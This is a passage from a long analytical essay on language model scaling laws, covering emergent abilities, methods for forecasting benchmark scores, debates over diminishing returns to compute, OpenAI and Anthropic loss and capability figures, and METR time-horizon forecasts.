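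One instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both scored at chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's architecture or its next-token objective caused this, and suggested training a different kind of model. PaLM then scored well above chance with the same basic design and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. A lack of improvement up to a given scale is therefore weak evidence that more scale will not help.

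The main objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has *n* tokens, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that it earns a point only if they are all right. Its chance of a point is p^n:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Ten in a row | Thirty in a row |
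|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 74% |

When accuracy per token rises from 80 to 95 percent, the chance of getting ten tokens in a row right rises from about 11 to 60 percent. If *L* is the average loss on an answer's *n* tokens, the chance that the whole answer is correct is e^(−nL). As *L* falls smoothly, this chance therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then climbs, and the climb starts later for longer answers. According to Quanta Magazine, the three researchers rescored addition problems by how many digits a model got right and found that addition improved gradually as models grew. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that bigger models do perform better, but that he saw no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

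Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In six of their BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes where the scores were still at chance. They thought this could be only part of the explanation, because scores also jump on many multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is one letter rather than a long string of tokens. They also couldn't predict from the smooth loss at what scale the score would start to rise sharply.

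Later experiments support them on the first point. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark, with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct choice and the squared error of its probabilities. Like accuracy, both measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looks at models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On addition problems of unfamiliar length, the runs fell into two clusters, even when the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. If a run tends either to pick up a skill or to miss it, a chart with one run at each size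 can show a jump that an average over many runs would smooth out. All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

A smoother measure solves only half of the forecaster's problem, because people often need all-or-nothing success. A bookkeeper has no use for a total with four of its five digits right, and a program with one wrong token may not run. The forecaster can extrapolate the smooth measure but then has to convert it back into the score that matters, and for a new kind of task nobody may know which measure to use. A 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills, and that nobody can say which abilities the next tenfold increase will bring. Its argument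 about measures has held up better than its suggestion that scaling might already be over, which has aged badly.

### Learning from models that already exist

An ability can appear quickly and still be predictable. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto argue that emergent abilities looked so mysterious partly because there was too little data. If a chart has only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a steep S-curve looks like a step. To get more data without training new models, they pooled 77 open base models from 21 families.

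Compute alone can't put different families on one scale, because some developers get much more out of it than others. So Ruan and colleagues first looked for a common measure of ability. They took each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks and searched for the few weighted combinations that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97 percent. The first, which is roughly a model's overall ability, captured nearly 80 percent. With *S* for ability and *C* for compute, their model is

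S = θ log C + ν

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α)))

The constants α and β depend only on the task, while θ and ν differ between model families. A tenfold increase in compute raised overall ability by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family but by only 0.13 in its older OPT family. (In the full version, *S* has three parts.)

They fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. For unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, they fitted on 47 models and tested on 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted only on models with much less compute, because too many of the 47 were already close to perfect. The typical error was 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 when they based predictions on training compute instead of ability. In May 2024, they also registered predictions for models that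 did not yet exist. The models released by September, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, followed the curves well. On AgentBench, which tests models on tasks that take many steps, curves fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 to within about 1.5 points.

This is good evidence that sharp rises can be orderly. But forecasting with this method requires the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. To make a prediction from a compute budget, a forecaster must first extrapolate *S* within one family and assume that the developer's efficiency stays the same.

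### How often a simple curve fits

Lourie and colleagues examined how many tasks follow a simple scaling law. They took 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and plotted performance on each against loss, after a transformation that should turn a well-behaved trend into a straight line. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, showed a straight line. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated erratically, improved suddenly or showed no trend.

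Small decisions could also reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training corpora looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used the same training text and differed in details such as the number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one of the studies, but only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

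A much more optimistic result came out five months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out loss altogether and predicted accuracy *Q* directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled *Q* so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q. A model that starts at 6 percent would then score 25, 50, 71 and 84 percent, which is an S-curve. The calculation with ten tokens would give the same curve if the loss on those tokens fell as a power of compute, although Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why their formula works.

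Their data came from 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For each of 12 benchmarks, they fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the worst was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula, which allows for one bend in the trend, had an average error of 2.5 points. Two-step methods missed by more than 4 points, often despite fitting the smaller runs better, because errors in predicting the intermediate measure carried over into the predicted score.

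The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe throughout and well-established benchmarks. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which excludes the range where scores stay flat and forecasting is hardest. When they trained on web text alone, the models stayed at chance on programming and mathematics, so they had no runs to fit for those tasks. Their forecast also covered a factor of only 6.7, compared with the factor of 300 over which Marin forecast Delphi's loss. The result shows that once a model has begun to do a task, its developer can usually predict performance at the next step up in scale.

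Average loss may also be the wrong measure for predicting task performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested S-curves on 66 tasks using the true future loss, so the only error left was in the step from loss to task performance. The curves' predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average, compared with 1.99 for a small neural network that used a model's scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens. The paper also compares a version of the network that used only the early scores with one that used the scores and the average probability. The version without the average did better on eight of the ten benchmarks listed. Averaging can hide relevant differences, since two models can have the same average even if one is better at the tokens that matter for mathematics and the other at the tokens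 that matter for small talk.

Loss is a poor guide to task performance when comparing models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and by their scores on six hard benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. When the models were ranked instead by how well they predicted the worked solutions of three stronger models, the correlation with benchmark scores was 0.81. The 18 models had been through very different post-training, which can change scores greatly without making a model any better at predicting web text. The result therefore does not undermine the closer relationship between loss and scores within a single series of base models.

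### What a given amount of compute can reach

Because post-training varies so much, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to predict the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. They used about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained, and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve in the logarithm of compute so that 98 percent of the models score below it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves are at 83 percent for following instructions, 56 percent for MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54 percent for the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH.

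To test whether these limits last, they fitted the curve to the models of one period and checked what share of the next period's models scored below it. On four of the six benchmarks, covering knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On mathematics, new models kept scoring above the curve. For models with 13 billion parameters, the best realistic score on the hard MATH problems rose from 3 to 94 percent between the earliest and latest models in the data, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent.

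Base model scores suggest a reason for the difference. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the limit, so post-training adds little, whereas in mathematics they score far below it. Pretraining compute is therefore a fairly stable predictor of how much a model knows. In mathematics, forecasts from compute alone become outdated whenever post-training improves, and in this period they were always too low. The curves describe mostly open models, so a developer with an unusual training recipe could beat them on any of the six benchmarks.

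Improvement is uneven within a single benchmark or language too. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* measures loss on MMLU questions by subject. For models trained on openly licensed text, the humanities were 29 percent behind science and engineering at 10^18 FLOP but within 5 percent at 10^20. Varieties of English did not converge like this. With each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 percent on American English, while Nigerian English fell a further 0.3 to 0.8 percent behind. In one set of models, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other and ended about 5 and 2 percent behind American English, respectively. The varieties with the most English speakers online improved fastest, which suggests that a group gains more from scale when it writes more on the web.

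### Leaked tests and saturated benchmarks

All these methods assume that a higher score means more ability. This assumption fails if test questions have leaked into the training data, which is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve half the problems in a benchmark, and a fifth of the problems were in its training data with their answers. If it has memorized all of those, it scores 60 percent instead of 50. On the illustrative curve above, where ten times as much compute raises a model's score from 50 to 71 percent, the same gain would take almost three times as much compute. Newer models train on more text, collected later, so any given test is more likely to be in their training data. Contamination can therefore increase with scale, and the higher scores it produces can be mistaken for gains in ability.

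Ruan and colleagues note that their method does not account for contamination. Zhang and colleagues tested for it with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Models released before then could not have seen the problems. If later models had memorised them, they should do better on AIME than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The comparison would also miss contamination that raised the later models' scores on both tests.

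Saturation distorts trends in the opposite direction, by making progress seem to stop. If 3 percent of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97 percent, and models near that level are hard to tell apart. An improvement from 90 to 95 percent looks small on a chart, though it halves the number of mistakes. Saturation can also make model size seem irrelevant. Models with 13 billion parameters can now reach 94 percent on the hard MATH problems, which leaves larger models little room to score higher. Larger models remain ahead on MMLU-Pro, where there is still room to improve.

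Researchers respond to saturation by writing harder tests, and they often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, as was done for ANLI. A benchmark built this way starts with artificially low scores, so some of the later improvement is due to the choice of questions. Finnveden thought that selection also partly explained why the 11 categories in his charts started and ended at similar levels, since researchers had picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the language models of the time.

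## Whether returns to scale are diminishing

People who disagree about diminishing returns are often measuring different things. Extra compute reduces a model's loss, improves its ability at tasks and, if customers want that ability, adds economic value. Evidence that one of these gains is levelling off does not show whether the others are.

### Loss, capability and value

Suppose that a company trains four models, each on ten times the budget of the one before:

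| Training cost | Removable loss | Capability score | Value to customers | Value added per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.200 | 120 | $20 million | |
| $100 million | 0.140 | 130 | $300 million | $3.10 |
| $1 billion | 0.098 | 140 | $6 billion | $6.30 |
| $10 billion | 0.069 | 150 | $150 billion | $16.00 |

Each tenfold increase in spending leaves 70 percent of the removable loss, which matches the published Chinchilla constants. The other figures are invented. At each step, an extra dollar lowers the loss about a fourteenth as much as at the step before. Capability rises by ten points at each step, so each ten-point gain costs ten times as much as the last. Yet an extra dollar produces more value at every step, because value grows 15-fold, then 20-fold, then 25-fold, while cost grows tenfold each time.

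More generally, if value grows as cost^s, value per dollar rises when *s* is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. No scaling law includes *s*, which depends on what people will pay for a better model, and that can change abruptly. A law firm has little use for a model that makes one serious mistake per page of a contract, but it might hand over most of its contract work to a model that makes one serious mistake every thousand pages.

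OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that a pattern like the one in the table holds. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes him as writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence grows super-exponentially. The essay objects that "linearly increasing" means something only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has shown. This is a problem for the capability column, though less so for value, which can be measured in dollars. The newsletter writer Timothy B. Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), gives METR's time horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. That is a 45-fold increase on a linear scale and five and a half doublings on a logarithmic one, so the same two models can illustrate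 explosive or steady progress.

Evidence on value is thin, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models, per active business user, grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests to all its models grew 1.4-fold. Usage also tended to grow faster in departments where a new model had improved more on relevant tasks, though the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34. So businesses do turn to stronger models when they can. These usage figures don't show whether businesses will pay enough to cover the cost of training, and Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* puts the industry's total bet on scaling at more than a trillion dollars.

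### Ord's case that the returns are very poor

In January 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the laws behind this spending actually describe extremely inefficient growth. He starts from the compute exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, and defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as C^0.05. Turned around, this gives

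C ∝ accuracy^20

Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The exponent is about 11 for data and about 13 for parameters. Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but the exponents they have in mind are rarely above 3.

Ord finds the same pattern in a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rises along a straight line, but the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute needed, as one would expect of a brute-force search. Ord grants that the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were impressive, but each took about 70 times as much compute, and in most areas of life people would expect some improvement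 from 70 times the resources. Better algorithms do not change his view because, on the estimate he uses, they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year but leave the curve as steep as before.

The arithmetic is right, but the twentieth power depends on counting the whole loss, including the irreducible part. If one counts only the removable part, the published Chinchilla constants imply that halving it takes about a hundred times more compute, which is a lot but far less than a million times. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make things look worse, because their curve of loss against compute bends upwards from a straight line on logarithmic axes. But any curve with a floor bends this way as it approaches the floor, however quickly the removable part shrinks.

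Ord does not conclude that scaling was a mistake. Spending on training started so low that companies could multiply it by thousands, and he thinks a system that could do more than half of all human work might earn back the cost of even a very inefficient process. He also allows that financial returns may grow faster than costs, in which case the returns from each model could fund the next until power, chips or data ran out. He is pessimistic about the first columns of the table but leaves the last one open.

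### What a small fall in loss can buy

The main reply to Ord is that a small improvement in prediction can matter a great deal. Long tasks show why, because they resemble the answers that earn a point only if every token is right. If a model fails each step with probability *e*, and one failure ruins the whole, the longest task it completes half the time has *n* steps, where

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

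A model that fails 2 percent of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At a 1 percent failure rate the length rises to 69 steps, and at 0.5 percent to 138. The second improvement is half the size of the first but adds about twice as many steps. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites Sinha and colleagues (2025), who argue that when models carry out a fixed plan, shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in the length of task they can complete.

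OpenAI makes a claim similar to Gwern's about loss itself. In a November 2026 post, it predicts that loss will fall more slowly as models approach the unknown floor, but that smaller reductions will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

The reply works only if a lower average loss makes the steps that matter more reliable. Real tasks also leave more room for error than the formula does. A coding agent can run its code, see the error and try again, so its success rate may improve for reasons unrelated to its chance of error at each step. If *e* falls by 30 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, the length of the task grows only about 1.4-fold each time. Each increase in compute then lowers *e* by less than the previous one did but adds more to the task length, which still grows much more slowly than compute.

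### Hooker's small models

According to Dubach's summary of *On the slow death of scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker denies that bigger models are reliably better. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and found that compact models increasingly outscored much larger ones. She argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that the industry has let "a painfully simple formula" crowd out work on algorithms, data and architecture.

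Her examples are good evidence that parameter count is a poor measure of ability, but weaker evidence about returns to compute, because a smaller model may have used just as much compute as a larger one. Chinchilla, for example, used as much as Gopher. The smaller models are also newer than the ones they beat, with better data and training recipes. A better recipe lowers error at every scale, so a newer small model can beat an older large one even if scaling helps as much as before. To show that scale has stopped helping, one would have to train a large model with the new recipe and find it no better than the small one. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome would depend on the test, since small models have nearly caught up in mathematics but not on MMLU-Pro.

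Some small models also get part of their ability from large ones, a point raised in the first serious argument over whether scaling had stalled.

### The reported wall of late 2024

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes how, by the end of 2024, the leading companies had gone about a year without releasing a much larger model that was dramatically better. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its new family, by the end of the year, but then removed the date from its website. Google kept releasing small and medium versions of Gemini but no successor to its large model. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming Gemini model was falling short of Google's expectations. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on its predecessors far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

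SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, disputed that anything had gone wrong. It wrote that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved as expected for its scale, and that the company was using it to generate training data for the medium-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's outputs. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. With that price gap, there is little commercial reason to sell a large model if most of its ability can be passed on to a smaller one.

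Understanding AI replied that both accounts could be true. OpenAI had just launched a $200-a-month subscription, so companies clearly believed that some customers would pay a lot for a better model. If Orion or Opus had been much better, some company would have sold it. This is a sensible inference about value, and perhaps about capability. It is weak evidence about loss, because "quality" and "expectations" are not measurements of prediction error, and a model could have reached its predicted loss exactly and still been disappointing.

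### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet), a smaller model. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that GPT-4.5 scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten and that OpenAI then quietly retired it.

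The loss figures that came out in late 2026 make the GPT-4.5 run look less like a failure of the scaling law. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code was about 0.91 and GPT-4.5's was 0.876, a fall of just under 4 percent. The published Chinchilla formula gives about the same percentage for a tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures are for code and the formula is for web text, and because OpenAI's algorithms had presumably improved between the two models, which should have lowered the loss further. Still, the loss fell by a plausible amount. But the improvement was very expensive, and by then there was a cheaper way to improve models.

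GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. To some observers this confirmed that scaling was dead, but the supply of chips offers a simpler explanation. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. GPT-4 had taken around 25,000 of the older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data. A hundred times as much work on H100 chips, each about three times as good, comes to

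25,000 × 100 / 3 ≈ 830,000 chips

for the same three months. You thought that a run of 10^27 FLOP, which is roughly 50 times GPT-4's compute, would need at least 200,000, and probably more. Either figure would have taken a huge share of OpenAI's chips away from other work. One estimate put 44 percent of the company's compute into answering users' requests, and the rest had to cover both training and the experiments that precede it. Most companies would also have had to link several data centres for one run, which is less efficient.

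The earlier pace of releases also could not have lasted. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company has to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic. A release every three years would still require nearly fivefold annual growth.

Meanwhile, reinforcement learning offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost, so a company would spend less on pretraining even if the returns to pretraining had not changed. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said that pretraining was on hold until reasoning caught up, not dead. He expected returns to reasoning to settle into the same logarithmic pattern once researchers had used up the easy improvements. Epoch AI's researchers thought that post-training could keep growing at its 2025 rate for little more than another year.

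Grok 4 is a counterexample that carries some weight. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that the company had tried to force a result by spending money. If he is right, scaling without the best algorithms was a poor use of money in 2025, much as Hooker would predict.

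### The loss falls again

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. Apart from GPT-4.5, losses then stayed almost flat until early 2026, when they began to fall about seven times as fast as they had before. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76.

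These differences are larger than they look. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 percent. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that improvement makes the whole passage e^15, or about 3 million, times as probable. The model doesn't need to reproduce OpenAI's code word for word, but this factor gives an idea of how much better it has to fit the text for the average loss to fall by 0.15.

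The series refutes the idea that pretraining had reached its limit in 2024, but "pretraining" here includes everything that goes into a base model, not just its scale. OpenAI attributes most of the recent fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work, without saying how much each contributed. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka welcomes the data as proof that pretraining still improves, and says he would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that chart, it is hard to infer the return on a unit of compute from the fall in loss over time.

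OpenAI lists several weaknesses of its measure. Developers use different test data, loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and the measure misses advances made after pretraining. The size of the progress is also uncertain because the irreducible loss is unknown. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 29 percent of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss on this code is 0.40, but 58 percent if it is 0.65. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when its models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones.

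Ord worried that the shape of the chart might be an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it, but concedes that the sample of held-out code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When each token covers more text, it is harder to predict. If GPT-4o's tokens covered 3 percent more text, an equally good model's loss would rise by about 3 percent, from 0.91 to 0.94. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress between those two models and made the later fall look more sudden. It could hardly have caused the fall in 2026, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

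The choice of test text is a more serious concern. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the settings that developers tune. A company that raised that share would probably lower its loss on code by more than its loss on other writing. Anthropic has since published a loss curve that also falls over time, so OpenAI's code is not the only evidence for the downward trend.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

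Anthropic's curve came with a rebuttal. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, it does not register reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

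| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The score rose by 10 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower.

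GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin, so pretraining still helped. But reinforcement learning, together with the long chains of reasoning it teaches models to write, added more than twice as much. GPT-4.5 was well behind both reasoning models, although a projection from pretraining alone would have ranked it first.

The table doesn't show the cost of those gains. Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales even worse than pretraining, and that most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer. A company pays for pretraining once, but longer thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. The AECI doesn't account for that expense, so a model can gain 22 points and still be worse value for an easy task.

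Four models are also too few to establish how the two kinds of training combine. If their effects added up, giving GPT-4.5's base model the training that produced o3 would yield a score of about 159. But they might reinforce each other, because a model that knows more has more to reason with, or overlap, because both fix the same errors. The same uncertainty affects the mathematics results, which OpenAI links to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. As Zvi observes, everything about these models was improving at once, so we can't conclude from the correlation that the lower loss was responsible.

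OpenAI proposed loss as one basis for shared limits on AI development. Kaplan replied that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under a tenth of the compute GPT-5 would have used a year earlier had the old pattern held. Yet Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

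The best evidence on whether returns to scale are diminishing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. According to the findings Zvi quotes, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration.

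Compute was still growing, and METR does not claim that it had stopped helping. But if compute growth did not speed up while score growth nearly doubled, a forecaster who had carefully measured the points gained per tenfold increase in compute before October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the gains that followed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance in research, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. This assistance also blurs the line between scale and ideas, because AI assistants run on compute too, though that compute is not counted in the total for the training run.

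The size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the speedup may not extend to messier work. The staff's reports are also hard to reconcile with the scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that is accurate, a twelvefold gain in research labour only doubled the pace of progress, which would mean steeply diminishing returns. But people may just be bad at judging their own productivity.

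This was the second acceleration in about two years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier one to April 2024, after which the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Here too, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Both accelerations raised ability more than one would have expected from the growth of pretraining compute, and a scaling law could not have predicted when either would happen.

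### The forecast of a plateau

Against this background, a forecast from February 2026 makes a useful test. Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data on time horizons fit an approaching plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They took the 15 models that had set records and fitted an S-curve to their horizons:

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the timing. Such a curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential long before its midpoint, and its growth slows after the midpoint. METR had placed the midpoint far in the future, but the new fit put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

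Much of the disagreement came from how the two groups measured error. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two mattered as much for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gave the early doublings almost no weight. By that measure, the error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to METR and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

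Their second model multiplied two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, on the theory that rapid growth in reasoning had taken over as base models levelled off. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its midpoint, and then levels off. In their fit, the base-model curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would reach its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast began to diverge from METR's in early July 2026. They expected a plateau unless there was another breakthrough as important as reasoning.

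The single S-curve has failed. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, and GPT-5, which appeared two months after the fitted midpoint, had a horizon of about 3 hours, so the ceiling should have been around 6 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so that result alone could not settle the matter. The next result could, because METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, as quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

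The two-part forecast is harder to check directly, because METR's tasks became too easy at about the time the forecast was due to diverge. Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what the tasks could measure, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes the suite as nearing saturation. Indirect evidence counts against the forecast. OpenAI's base models improved fastest in 2026, more than a year after the fitted midpoint for base models, and Anthropic's scores were still accelerating in October, four months after the midpoint for reasoning.

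Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, and that they could not rule out continued exponential growth. They were right about the fragility, since the data available in February could not distinguish the two curves. Their picture of successive S-curves also fits the record fairly well: gains from pretraining slowed, reasoning became the main source of progress, and AI-assisted research and better base models followed. But it gives forecasters no way to tell from the current curves whether another is about to begin.

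## How much training data there is and what repeating it does

The scaling formula assumes that developers can always get more tokens. If the supply is fixed, the data penalty B/D^β stays the same however many parameters the model has. At the compute-optimal split, the penalties for too few parameters and too few tokens are roughly equal, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would eliminate only about half of the removable loss. To keep shrinking both penalties, a developer has to increase parameters and tokens together, at about 20 tokens per parameter if Chinchilla's ratio holds.

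A model ten times larger than Chinchilla therefore needs 14 trillion tokens, and one a hundred times larger needs 140 trillion. Putting N = D/20 into C ≈ 6ND gives the tokens for any compute budget:

D = √(20C / 6)

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) estimate in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The formula gives 41 trillion tokens for that much compute.

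### The stock of public text

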